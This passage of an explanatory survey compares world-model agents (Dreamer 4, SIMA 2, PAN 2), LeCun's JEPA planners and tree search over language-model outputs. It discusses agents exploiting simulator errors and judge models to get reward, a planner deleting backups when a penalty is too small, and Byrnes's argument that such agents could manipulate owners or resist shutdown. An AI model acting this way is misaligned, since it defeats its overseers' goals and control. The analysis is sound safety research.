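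Real simulators make systematic errors, which are easier to exploit than random ones. After a player places a few blocks in Oasis, the simulator tends to add large structures that nobody built. An agent trained there to build a wall could learn to place three blocks and wait for the rest to appear. In Dreamer 4, items in the inventory sometimes change into other items, so an agent rewarded for iron could learn to keep looking at its stone until some of it turned into iron. Both exploits are hypothetical, but they would work in the simulator and fail in the actual game.

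DreamerV3 can correct its world model's errors because it keeps playing the real game. If the actor tries a trick that works only in imagination, the trick fails in the real game and the world model learns from the new recordings. Short rollouts also help, because each starts from a real situation and errors can build up over only 16 steps.

Dreamer 4 never gets this correction during training, so its designers penalized the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitator, much as language model developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting probabilities. The penalty keeps the agent near behaviour that the recordings cover, where the simulator is most reliable. It also limits how far the agent can improve on the contractors, and it offers little protection against exploits that consist of ordinary behaviour, such as opening the inventory.

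The researchers took two further precautions against overly optimistic predictions. They gave the agent extra examples of successful play to imitate, but didn't train the world model on them, because it might then have learned to predict success too often. They called such predictions "optimistic generations". They also designed the network so that the task cannot directly influence the world model's predictions. People in the recordings who were looking for diamonds often found them, so a world model that received the task as an input might show diamonds to an agent because it was looking for them.

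A planner that used the same faulty model at decision time would also tend to choose actions that exploit the model's errors. With either method, results from the real environment, such as Dreamer 4's 1,000 games, matter more than any score in the simulator, because a trick that works only in the simulator won't improve the real results.

### Genie 3 and SIMA 2

Dreamer 4 simulates one game precisely, while Genie 3 is designed for breadth and generates a new world from a description. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a user can also change the weather or introduce objects and characters while exploring, which gives agents more "what if" situations to learn from. Genie 3 keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes, which is long for a model of this kind but shorter than a 20-minute search for a diamond.

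Genie 3 offers breadth but limited control. Hafner and colleagues report that they could not run their Minecraft tests on it because it accepts only camera movements and one general-purpose "interact" button. They also consider models of this type too imprecise about how objects interact to be much use for training capable agents. Their own approach competes with Genie's, although both come from Google DeepMind.

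SIMA 2, the agent that practises in these worlds, builds on Google's Gemini and plays three-dimensional games by following instructions. Its predecessor needed step-by-step direction, but SIMA 2 can make multi-step plans and discuss them with the user, according to InfoQ's *SIMA 2 Uses Gemini and Self-Improvement to Generalize across Unseen 3D and* (2025).

SIMA 2 first learns from human demonstrations. It can then move to a new game and improve through self-directed play, with Gemini providing feedback. The developers use the resulting experience to train the next version of the agent. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this cycle also worked in newly created Genie environments. The Decoder reports that the agent completed tasks in generated worlds it had not seen, but still struggles with long, multi-step tasks and has a limited memory.

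There is good evidence that SIMA 2's skills carry over to unfamiliar worlds, but the benefit of practice in Genie is harder to judge. An agent that improves in generated worlds may have learned general skills or patterns specific to the generator. A better test would let only one of two copies of the agent practise in Genie, then compare both in an ordinary game or on a robot.

A policy can also exploit Gemini's feedback. Minecraft records whether the player has an iron pickaxe, whereas a policy judged by a language model can earn a high score by producing a scene that only looks like success. Generated worlds and judgements allow almost unlimited practice, but without the outside check a real game provides.

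### PAN 2

SIMA 2 keeps the language model and the simulator separate, whereas PAN 2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, puts a language model inside the simulator. Given a scene and an action, the language model writes a structured, timed description of what will happen, and a video model shows what it will look like (Xing, 2026, *PAN 2*). The first *PAN* (2025) also based its predictions on a language model, but it passed latent states to the video model instead of a readable description.

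The developers want agents to use such simulations before they act, an approach they call "simulative reasoning", according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The agent would plan at decision time, using video as its forecast. There is some second-hand evidence that this helps. *Beyond Pretty Videos* reports that an agent that could consult the first PAN succeeded 26.7% more often on open-ended plans and 23.4% more often on structured ones than the same agent on its own.

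PAN 2's headline planning result measures only how reliably the simulator can simulate a plan it is given, not whether it can find a good one. The developers gave it plans with several steps and checked whether its video showed each step happening. It got 75.1% of steps right and completed 34.0% of whole plans.

The two figures are consistent if errors are roughly independent and a typical plan has about four steps, since 0.751⁴ is 32%. Xing expects completion to grow rapidly as individual steps become more reliable, and the arithmetic supports this for short plans. At 95% per step, a four-step plan would succeed 81% of the time, but a 20-step plan would still fail almost two times in three.

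PAN 2 came first among six models on this test. PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, notes in *MBZUAI, LLM이 행동 시간표를 쓰고 29B 확산 모델이 영상으로 옮기는 오픈 월드* (2026) that PAN 2's lead of 1.5 percentage points is within the variation between repeated runs. A rival, MiniMax-H3, did better on single actions and in human ratings. PAN 2's developers also designed the evaluation. They argue in *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) that existing tests of world models reward visual quality and neglect whether a simulation follows instructions over several steps. That criticism is fair, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

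In the most informative test, PAN 2 completed no plans when its developers removed either the language model or the video model's contribution. The language model seems to keep track of what should happen, and the video model seems to predict what that looks like. According to PyTorchKR, the released files contain only the 29-billion-parameter video model, and users choose their own language model to write the timetable. The clips last up to 20 seconds.

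### Where language models remain

Among these systems, Dreamer 4 is the strongest evidence that world models could displace language models. It chooses its actions without a language model and beats an agent built on one. But it plays only one game, its tasks come from a list of 20, and people have to put those tasks in order. Hafner and his colleagues list language understanding among the things to add.

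The broader systems all keep a language model. In SIMA 2, the language model chooses the actions and the agent practises in a simulator, Genie, while in PAN 2 the language model helps make the predictions. Both are forms of addition, but SIMA 2 also involves some absorption, because what the agent learns in Genie is stored in its own network and it doesn't need the simulator when it acts.

A robotics test suggests that simulated practice could help most with physical skills such as grasping. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine leading language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine got full marks for steering it through a warehouse. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes, and none of them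 got any laundry into a washing machine. The language models could direct the robot but could not reliably make it grasp things. A policy trained in a good simulator might supply that skill and leave the language model in charge, but the simulator would have to model contact and friction accurately, and current ones get such details wrong.

### The four questions

1. Dreamer predicts results in a separate world model, but only during training. At the moment of choice it runs no forecast. SIMA 2 likewise uses Genie for practice, although it can also reason about a plan in words before acting. PAN 2 is the exception, since its developers intend agents to consult it before each choice.
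2. Learned estimates of reward and value score Dreamer's rollouts, and they derive from events in the game. SIMA 2 relies partly on Gemini's judgement, which is easier to satisfy with the appearance of success.
3. The finished Dreamer agent draws one action from its policy and compares it with nothing. The comparison happened earlier, when training judged each imagined rollout against the critic's expectation.
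4. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps, less than a second of Minecraft, and its critic extends the view to perhaps a minute before the discount leaves almost nothing. Anything that happens later can affect its behaviour only through the milestones that people chose to reward.

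## LeCun's JEPA programme and its plan to replace language models

Dreamer 4 chooses its actions without a language model, but it only plays Minecraft. Yann LeCun wants to build general-purpose systems that also choose their actions without one. He proposes a planner built around a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that predicts a summary of what will happen instead of an image or text. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company based on this idea. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he again called language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026. In a 2026 lecture at Brown University, he advised researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

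### The case against language models

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are becoming "really good at generating code", but that this won't lead to human-level intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, so a system could have many trained skills and still lack it. Some of his arguments have held up better than others.

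One argument is that text contains too little information about the world. By the lecture's estimate, a large language model trains on 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves. The two totals are nearly equal, and much of what a child sees repeats the moment before or is the kind of detail that JEPA is meant to discard. Language models can also learn from video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) connected a JEPA video encoder to a language model and got the best results at the 8-billion-parameter scale on several video question-answering tests. The data argument is a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't show that language models need to be replaced.

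LeCun also argues that generative prediction, which tries to reproduce every detail, works for text but not for images or sensor readings. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no model can list every possible next video frame, and a network that must predict just one tends to produce a blurry average. The lecture illustrates this blur with work from 2016. Dreamer 4 has since simulated Minecraft well enough to train an agent, so generative prediction can work on video. LeCun's better argument is about how much computation generative prediction takes, and V-JEPA 2 provides some evidence for it.

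His third complaint is that an agent built on a language model maps a state straight to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". That was a fair description of early agents. But reasoning models can write out possible steps and weigh them before acting, and the Sokoban agent learned to look ahead without a designed world model. LeCun also grants in the lecture that AI can win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to explain if these systems can't reason. He could answer that proving theorems doesn't require knowing what happens when someone tips a cup.

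In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that models that write one token at a time must drift into error. If each token has an independent chance e of spoiling the answer beyond repair, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, a 1,000-token program would work about once in 23,000 attempts. Language models write working programs longer than that, so errors must be much rarer, or the models must be able to repair many of them, for example after a failed test. JEPA planners also accumulate errors, because they feed their own predictions back in to look further ahead. Assran and colleagues name this as an obstacle to long plans.

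The argument from physical skill has held up best. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can load a dishwasher on the first try. In the humanoid robot test, language models mostly failed at the same task. But JEPA hasn't matched human efficiency either. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and the robots it controls move cups and boxes.

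Finally, LeCun objects that language models have no lasting memory beyond a fixed window of text. Developers partly work around this by letting agents save notes and look them up later. Current JEPA planners also lack lasting memory. *Stuck in Place* (2026) adds a memory to one, but it resets in every episode.

The arguments about video and physical skill support adding a model of the physical world to today's systems. Whether that model could replace the language model depends on whether a planner of the kind LeCun proposes can also do the other tasks that language models do now.

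### The 2022 architecture

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketches a complete agent inspired by the brain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) divides the agent into six modules.

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
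- The cost module outputs one number for the agent's "discomfort". It adds an intrinsic cost, which designers write by hand and which never changes, to the output of a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The critic is a value function with the sign reversed.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.
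- Short-term memory holds the current state, the predicted states and their costs.

The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again, a method called model predictive control. LeCun would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. The 2022 proposal left large parts open, and Meta AI acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to train the critic or the configurator.

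The world model is a JEPA. Suppose x is a segment of video and y is the next segment. One encoder turns x into a representation sₓ, another turns y into s_y, and a predictor learns to predict s_y from sₓ. An ordinary video generator would have to produce y itself. A driver needs to know whether the car ahead will brake, but not where each leaf on a roadside tree will be. The encoder can leave the leaves out of s_y, so a JEPA doesn't have to predict them. For uncertainty that matters, such as whether the car will turn left or right, the predictor can take an extra input z, and different values of z give different plausible futures.

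This freedom is also JEPA's main weakness, because the encoder can "collapse" and give every video the same representation. Every JEPA therefore needs a way to force the encoder to keep information.

LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs to handle long tasks. A lower level predicts in detail over a short time, while a higher level predicts in less detail over a longer time and sets subgoals for the level below. In his lecture's example, someone in a New York office wants to be in Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport, the next plans to go down to the street and take a taxi, and so on until the lowest level plans muscle movements. The systems that researchers have tested on robots and in simulators, described next, have only one level.

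### How V-JEPA 2-AC plans a movement

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, is the largest test of the idea on real robots. It was trained in two stages.

In the first, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from internet video. The researchers hid patches of each clip and trained a predictor to supply the representations of the hidden patches. To prevent collapse, the targets came from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly followed those of the first. The training didn't involve actions, so the model could fill in missing parts of a video but couldn't predict what would happen if a robot moved.

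The second stage added actions. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included failures, and the researchers used no rewards or task labels. Each action was the change in the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand between two frames a quarter of a second apart.

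To use the model, a person gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The robot then repeats this cycle:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a representation z and the goal picture into a representation z_g.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random from a bell curve centred on no movement. It caps each at about 13 centimetres, because larger movements are rare in the training data.
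3. For each candidate a, the predictor P computes the representation that would follow, given the position s of the robot's hand.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between that prediction and the goal, ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁, which adds up the differences between the two sets of numbers. A lower score is better.
5. It keeps the best candidates, moves the bell curve to their average, adjusts the curve's width to their spread, and draws again. After ten rounds it settles on the centre of the curve.
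6. The robot carries out that action, takes a new picture and starts again.

The refinement in step 5 is called the cross-entropy method. Suppose the best move is 9 centimetres to the right and the first candidates are −6, −1, 3, 8 and 12. The best two are 8 and 12, so the next round draws from a narrower curve centred on 10.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations. These are the average success rates, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory:

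| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Planning clearly outperformed this imitation-trained model, which had trained on far more robot data. But the individual percentages are rough. V-JEPA 2-AC scored higher at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though placing a box requires grasping it first.

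The researchers also ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to robot actions. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. This is LeCun's best evidence against generative world models. It isn't a fully fair test of accuracy, because Cosmos considered only 80 candidates per round and the team that adapted it had also built V-JEPA 2-AC. But a planner that has to simulate thousands of futures benefits greatly when each simulation takes little compute.

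V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one step ahead. It picks the movement whose immediate result looks most like the goal picture, so it can't choose a movement that leads away from the goal at first. Picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere requires such movements, so people supplied the long-range plan, as they did with Dreamer's milestones. They gave the robot three pictures to work towards in turn: the cup in the gripper (4 steps), the cup near its destination (10 steps) and the cup in place (4 steps). At 16 seconds each, planning the 18 steps takes nearly five minutes.

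The model also had to infer the directions "left" and "forward" from a single camera, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but a movement of about 5 centimetres scored best. The robot replans after every step, so it can make up such a shortfall with another movement.

### LeWorldModel and where JEPA planning breaks

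A billion-parameter encoder is expensive to experiment with. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, whose authors include LeCun, trained a complete JEPA with 15 million parameters in a few hours on one graphics processor. It learns from recordings of images and actions, without rewards, by reducing

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent state. The second prevents collapse. It measures how far the values of the latent states Z along each of 1,024 random directions depart from a bell curve. An encoder that gives every image the same output does very badly on this measure. The researchers had to tune only λ, whereas PLDM, the most similar earlier JEPA, had six settings to tune.

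The LeWorldModel paper tests planning on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T), moving a cube with a robot arm, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and walking between two rooms. LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T was 18% higher than PLDM's. It also beat DINO-WM, a planner built on a large pretrained image encoder, at pushing and reaching, but did slightly worse with the cube. LeWorldModel finished planning in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

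Surprisingly, it did worst relative to its rivals on the simplest task, the two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the anti-collapse term caused this. Two coordinates are enough to describe a position in the rooms, but the term pushes the encoder to spread its output over all 192 dimensions of the latent state.

The choice of score may also matter here. Two points on either side of a wall can have similar latent states even though the route between them is long. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) trains a model to estimate distance in time, and uses that estimate instead of straight-line distance for the rooms and the reaching arm. It reports success rates of 100% and 97% on those tasks. In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) predict the outcome of a whole candidate plan at once instead of step by step, and average 96.5% success over the four tasks. Success fell to 73.8% when they changed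 conditions mid-task in ways that training hadn't covered.

JEPA planning can fail when very little of the scene moves. If a small pusher and a block take up a tiny part of the image, the encoder can leave both out and still predict the rest almost perfectly. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) found that the model then becomes useless for planning. Adding a training task in which the network infers the action from the states before and after it fixed the problem in small models. In larger encoders, it restored the missing information but did not make planning successful.

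JEPA models also struggle with longer plans. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 74.7% to 33.3% and then 14.0% across three increasingly long planning horizons. The paper does support LeCun's view that predicting representations holds up better than predicting the input itself, especially with noisy observations and tasks that take 25 steps.

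Frequent replanning can also hide a poor world model. *Stuck in Place* cites findings that JEPA models often rank candidate actions in the wrong order, and that a planner can still succeed if it replans often enough to correct itself. Replanning helps a robot that has stopped short of a cup but not one that has knocked the cup off the table, so a benchmark made up of reversible tasks won't show whether a planner can avoid irreversible mistakes.

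### What AMI Labs has made public

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion for this research, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Michael Rabbat, who co-led the V-JEPA 2 work, is its vice-president for world models. Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun says the company is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months, as an ordinary AI startup might. The News International notes that LeCun gave no date for a first world model. AMI plans to release open-source code. Its early partners include the health company Nabla.

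The company has been open about its ideas, but its results are harder to find. LeCun's slides describe the intended architecture in some detail, and Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026) covers a talk by its research chief, Pascale Fung, on the advantages of JEPA over generative world models. The lecture credits V-JEPA and several related systems to "AMI Labs team members", but V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, and the *LeWorldModel* paper lists affiliations with Mila, a Samsung laboratory and three universities. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September, uses AMI as its main example of secrecy in the field. The evidence for JEPA therefore comes from short robot movements and small simulations. It would be much stronger if AMI built a system that handled long tasks without people choosing the subgoals.

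Some of the published work also suggests that JEPA may not replace language models. Assran and colleagues want to connect their planner to a language model so that people can state goals in words. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* proposes that a language model break a goal into stages for the planner, so the planner would supplement the language model. In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) use a JEPA objective to train language models themselves. If that works at scale, LeCun's method could become part of how language models are trained.

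### The guardrail claim

LeCun presents his architecture as safer than a language model as well as more capable. A language model's behaviour comes from habits that training has spread across its whole network. His agent would act only by searching for actions that minimise costs, and its designers would write those costs. In the lecture's diagrams, a task cost applies to the final predicted state and guardrail costs apply to every state on the way, so the planner looks for the actions that minimise

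C_task(s_T) + Σₜ G(sₜ)

Here s_T is the final state and G is the total guardrail cost of a state. LeCun concludes that such a system is controllable.

One advantage of this design is that the planner would apply a new guardrail at its next choice, with no retraining. In the server example, a guardrail against losing the backups would add the missing 500-point penalty. But the designers still have to think of the penalty and make it large enough. If deleting the backups freed 600 gigabytes instead of 200, the plan would score 600 − 500 = 100, which beats the 90 for archiving files, so the planner would delete the backups. An absolute prohibition would avoid this, but only if the world model predicts the loss. A JEPA is built to discard detail, and an encoder that can drop the block a robot is supposed to push could also drop something a guardrail is supposed to protect.

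No one has tested the claim on V-JEPA 2-AC or LeWorldModel, because both score plans only by how far the predicted result is from a goal picture. The 13-centimetre cap on V-JEPA 2-AC's movements is meant to keep its predictions accurate.

### Byrnes's objection

The best-known criticism concerns the intrinsic cost, the module that determines the agent's goals. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts most of the architecture as a possible route to powerful AI but argues that nobody knows what to write in this module.

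LeCun's 2022 paper suggests some possible drives for the agent, including analogues of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each would give the agent a reason to resist human control. A robot with a cost for low battery charge, and a good enough world model, will predict that people might not recharge it. The plan with the lowest cost may then be to secure its own power supply, perhaps by manipulating its owners. Removing these drives doesn't solve the problem, because an agent whose only goal is to design a better solar cell is also more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

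The paper also suggests social drives, such as a lower cost when the agent sees people happy. Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer would build such a drive. People could label video frames according to whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the robot. The engineer could train a network to predict the labels, then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. An agent that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin might then have a very low cost, since the people would be cheerful, grateful and in no pain.

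Byrnes traces this to two predictions that have to hold far outside the training data. The frozen network has to judge situations its labellers never saw, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans nobody has tried. The planner searches for the lowest cost, so it will tend to find the places where these predictions are wrong. A Dreamer agent can exploit errors in its simulator for the same reason.

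One reader pointed out that the cost module would probably receive the world model's latent states, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the frozen network generalise but would make labelling harder, because people would have to label states they can't read. He also asked how a fixed cost function could keep working when the meaning of the latent states shifts as the world model learns. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids this problem by freezing its encoder, but the encoder then can't learn anything new.

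Byrnes's criticism applies more directly to the 2022 proposal for an autonomous agent than to what LeCun's group has built so far. A robot that tries to match a picture one step at a time has no hunger and no opportunity to scheme. LeCun's 2026 lecture also puts less emphasis on innate drives and more on tasks and guardrails. That weakens the point about hunger and curiosity, but the solar-cell example still applies because it is about a task, and it becomes more relevant as planners look further ahead. Byrnes grants that the problem probably has a solution, since people are sometimes kind and something in the brain must make them so. He thinks researchers should find it before they build the rest of the agent.

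Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes repairing the design with an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much of each plan's appeal comes from social terms and how much from self-interested ones, such as power and resources. If a plan were unusually self-interested for its context, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure the actor. For example, saving battery power might reasonably dominate the plan for an arm movement but not the plan for a whole day. Leventov would also add critics trained to judge whether plans meet human standards in fields such as ethics and science.

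He concedes that the controller could fail and that the critics would require a lot of new science. A reader objected that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's standards mattered. The controller also depends on the social terms being right. The heroin plan gets nearly all its appeal from those terms, so the controller would let it through. It could catch an openly selfish plan but would miss one that exploits a bad measure of kindness.

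### Whether an explicit planner is easier to inspect

LeCun's design might still be safer than a learned policy if people could see what it was about to do, and *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that they could. The agent picks an action because it predicts that the action will lead to a particular low-cost state, so an overseer who can read the predicted states can check a plan for disasters before the agent carries it out. A policy that maps observations straight to actions gives the overseer no predicted states to check.

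Readers of that essay objected that a predicted state is still a long list of numbers. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) similarly notes that JEPAs produce no picture for a person to look at. The results from LeWorldModel are more encouraging. Simple classifiers could read the block's position from the model's latent states almost perfectly, and a decoder trained afterwards could turn predicted states back into recognisable images. Fine details, such as the angle of the robot's hand, were partly lost. The model's measured surprise rose when an object teleported, but not reliably when one changed colour. An overseer could therefore check where the model predicts objects will be in a small simulated scene, but couldn't check anything the encoder had left out.

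The advantage also depends on each module performing only its own function. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* warns that if engineers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator could learn policies of its own. The predicted results would then no longer fully explain what the agent does.

### The four questions

1. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel predict results in a separate world model before they act. The predictions are latent states, which researchers can partly decode.
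2. The score is the distance between the predicted state and a goal picture that a person supplies. The autonomous agent that LeCun envisages would use an intrinsic cost, a learned critic and guardrails, and no one has yet shown how to write the intrinsic cost safely.
3. V-JEPA 2-AC compares about 8,000 candidate movements before each action, in ten rounds of 800.
4. It looks one step ahead, or a quarter of a second of its training video. LeWorldModel plans over several steps but still only over short horizons. Anything longer depends on people choosing the subgoals, until someone builds the hierarchy that LeCun proposed in 2022.

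## Tree search over the outputs of language models

LeCun wants to replace the language model with a planner, but a less drastic approach keeps the language model and searches over its outputs. The model writes several answers, something scores them, and an ordinary program decides which to keep. In the simplest version, called best-of-n selection, the model writes n complete answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Tree search also scores unfinished answers, so it can drop weak ones early and spend more computation on promising ones.

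### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, gave an influential early demonstration with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can compute 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is one step, so the tree has three levels. At each level, the program does the following:

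1. It gives GPT-4 the numbers that remain and asks for possible next equations.
2. It asks GPT-4 to rate each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" for reaching 24. It does this three times per result, because the ratings vary.
3. It keeps the five best results and expands those.

The researchers used 100 fairly hard puzzles.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 4% | – |
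| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% | – |
| 100 chains, counted as solved if any is right | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree search, keeping one result per level | 45% | – |
| Tree search, keeping five results per level | 74% | $0.74 |

About 60% of the single chains had failed after the first equation, and GPT-4 then continued with numbers that couldn't make 24. With 100 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4 found a correct answer to only 49% of the puzzles. If every puzzle were equally hard, a 4% success rate per attempt would have solved 98% of them, so GPT-4 almost never solved the rest with a single chain. Tree search solved many more puzzles while generating slightly less text than the 100 chains.

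The game suits this method unusually well. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) estimates that four numbers allow nearly 13,000 distinct expressions, which an ordinary program could check in a moment. The tree search visited about 70 nodes per puzzle and called the model four times for each node, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). An ordinary program would be a more sensible way to play the game, but the experiment is evidence that search could compensate for a weakness in GPT-4.

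Gains on other tasks were more mixed. On school maths problems, where GPT-4 already got 86% right, tree search raised the score to 90%. In a writing task, readers preferred its passages to those from a single chain by 41 to 21, with 38 ties. But asking GPT-4 to revise its draft earned a slightly higher automatic score than tree search did. In small crosswords, the program often scored branches wrongly, abandoning some because GPT-4 didn't recognise rare words in them, such as "agend". The search solved 4 of 20 crosswords, and would have solved 7 if it had always picked the best grid it had explored.

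These results date from May 2023. Reasoning models have since learned to abandon a bad start and try another approach within a single chain of thought, which provides some of the same benefit without an external program.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a reasoning model with tree search, much as AlphaZero trains on its own searches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the attempt failed. The team prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps, searched over those steps using a value model, and trained both models on the resulting answers. The team planned to repeat this cycle so that better models would produce better searches.

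Text allows exponentially more continuations than chess allows moves, so the team limited how far the search could extend each node. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train because it had to judge whether an unfinished argument was promising, and since it guided every step of the search, its mistakes affected everything the search produced. A related method rewards each correct step of reasoning, but the team found it difficult to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored the steps.

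DeepSeek instead let the model write long answers and rewarded it when the final answer was right. On the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the resulting model solved 79.8% of problems in a single attempt. Taking the most common of many answers raised this to 86.7%, and for 90% of the problems at least one of 64 attempts was right. For GPT-4o, which did not have this training, taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Training mattered far more than search in this comparison, but search still helped the trained model.

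The DeepSeek team warns that its failure doesn't show that tree search can't work, and says the method could complement long reasoning. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used tree search during training. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, a record for that size, and used 5.7 times less computing time than an approach that trained for longer. This is a good result for a small model on problems with checkable answers, but it doesn't show whether tree search would help a frontier model, which can already explore many ideas in one long answer.

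### Search outside the model and inside it

A language model can also learn to do the search itself. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested both external and internal search with the same 2.7-billion-parameter model. They trained it entirely on text about four board games, including chess and Connect Four. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. It therefore serves as world model, policy and value function.

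In the external version, a separate program runs a tree search and calls the model to expand each node. The model's chess rating rose steadily as the search ran more simulations.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

The absolute ratings are rough because the versions with search are too slow to play at the speed the rating scale is based on. In Connect Four, where the model was weaker to begin with, search added at least 244 points.

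For the internal version, the researchers wrote out search trees as text, with positions, candidate moves, evaluations and a final choice, and trained the model to produce them. The model could then search in a single call, without a program to direct it. In one chess position it first rated the wrong move highest, but after writing out the likely replies it found the only winning move. It produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time and played better when asked for larger trees.

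External search adds a planner to the language model, while internal search absorbs planning into the model itself. Both improved play, so the experiment gives no reason to think a planner has to remain separate. But the internal version learned from trees that Stockfish and other game engines had helped to score. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a comparable value function for ordinary conversation.

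### AlphaProof and the Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics can provide a more reliable score than GPT-4's opinion of its own work, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which turns proving a theorem in Lean into a single-player game.

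A position in this game lists what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that simplifies the goal or splits it into parts. Each tactic subtracts one point, so the value of a position is minus the number of tactics still needed. A position that needs T more tactics gets a search score of γᵀ⁻¹, where γ is a discount below 1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal, AlphaProof gives priority to the part that looks hardest, because it has to prove every part.

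This design avoids many of the problems that made DeepSeek's search fail, even though tactics are also text and the number of possible tactics is unlimited. AlphaProof's network proposes a small sample of tactics at each position. Lean rejects those that don't work, and the search merges those that lead to the same position. If the search keeps returning to a position, the network proposes more. The value function also has a definite training target, because any completed proof shows how many tactics each of its positions still needed, while there is no such count for an unfinished paragraph of reasoning.

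To get enough practice problems, the team used a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but even a wrong translation gave AlphaProof something to prove or disprove. Training reduced the need for search, as it had for MuZero in Atari. The finished system solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

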